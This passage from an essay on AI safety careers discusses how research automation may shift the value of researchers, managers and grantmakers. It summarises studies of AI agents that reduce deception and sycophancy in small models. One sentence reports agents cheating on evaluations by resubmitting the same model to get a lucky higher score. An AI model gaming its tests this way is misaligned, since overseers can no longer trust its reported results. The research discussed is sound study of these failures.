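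In the model, a recruit who joins an average programme adds 1 unit a year. If σ is 0.5, one or two such recruits make up for the work lost when a researcher leaves to recruit full-time. If σ is 2, it takes almost four. One recruit who chooses programmes as well as she does would make up for that work alone, so a recruiter who believes in a wide spread should also care which programmes her recruits join.

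Asya's evidence that persuasion works comes mainly from surveys. In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents said that one of the four biggest influences on their careers was a programme or organisation that her team was funding. But the survey covered people who already worked on such risks or seemed likely to, so it can't show how many others took part in the same programmes and went into other work. She says she has no rigorous method for comparing this work with direct research.

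### If AI systems do more of the research

All these figures are based on the assumption that people carry out the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, skill in carrying it out will be easier to find, and skill in deciding what to research may become the scarce part. Two studies from summer 2026 give some idea of how far AI has taken over this work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small language models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score on several safety tests and tried again.

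For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. They estimate that running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, and they paid the researchers $150.

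The study also tested whether human direction helps. Thirty runs began from a researcher's idea and thirty from the agents' own, and both groups did about equally well. This is evidence against the view that people will keep their jobs by telling AI systems which methods to try, at least on problems like these. All the runs had access to the same survey of published research, so the agents were still relying on much earlier human work.

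People chose the ten problems and the tests that defined success. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, calls choosing which problem to work on "strategic taste" and choosing how to tackle it "tactical taste". The agents needed little help with tactics once someone had picked the problem and provided a way to measure progress. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check. They also list new or rare failures as a problem, because agents have nothing to improve against until someone builds a test. The study's title on Anthropic's blog was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title makes a narrower claim by including "well-characterized".

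In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents without such a measure. They gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers. The original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

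The agents' first ideas were similar to those the original authors started with. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

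Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, failed in much the same ways when tested on one of the questions. These weaknesses may not last, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

The studies suggest that automation will affect the jobs unevenly. Where a good test exists, an organisation can try a hundred methods instead of choosing one, so a researcher whose main skill is picking methods or running experiments loses some of her advantage. Someone who can identify an important failure and build a test that agents can't easily cheat becomes more valuable. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, for instance by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Programme managers and grantmakers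 who write the tests for a field already do part of this work.

Automation may take over some of a research manager's work, such as planning routine experiments and commenting on drafts. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked someone to tell them which criticism mattered and when to give up on an approach. A good manager does this for junior researchers, and could do it for people who direct large numbers of agents. If each of her 20 researchers produced five times as much, improving their output by 10 per cent would add as much as 10 researchers produce today, instead of 2. A researcher's own output would also rise fivefold, so automation alone would not change which of the two jobs is better.

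Automation could also make personal fit less important. If AI agents write the proofs, an engineer with no experience in formal verification might be able to contribute to it, and she would then have less reason to stay in a weaker programme that suits her skills. She would still need to know enough to notice when the agents had proved the wrong thing.

The main change for grantmakers may be the number of ideas they have to judge. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Suppose a grantmaker receives ten times as many proposals, and so funds one in a hundred instead of one in ten. With a σ of 1 and an accuracy of 0.5, the multiplier rises from 2.2 to 3.4. But if she has so little time for each proposal that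 her accuracy falls to 0.25, the multiplier is 1.9, lower than before the extra proposals arrived.

Even the rise to 3.4 depends on the new proposals being as varied as the old ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. A hundred proposals that similar may offer a grantmaker little more choice than ten from people who disagree with one another.
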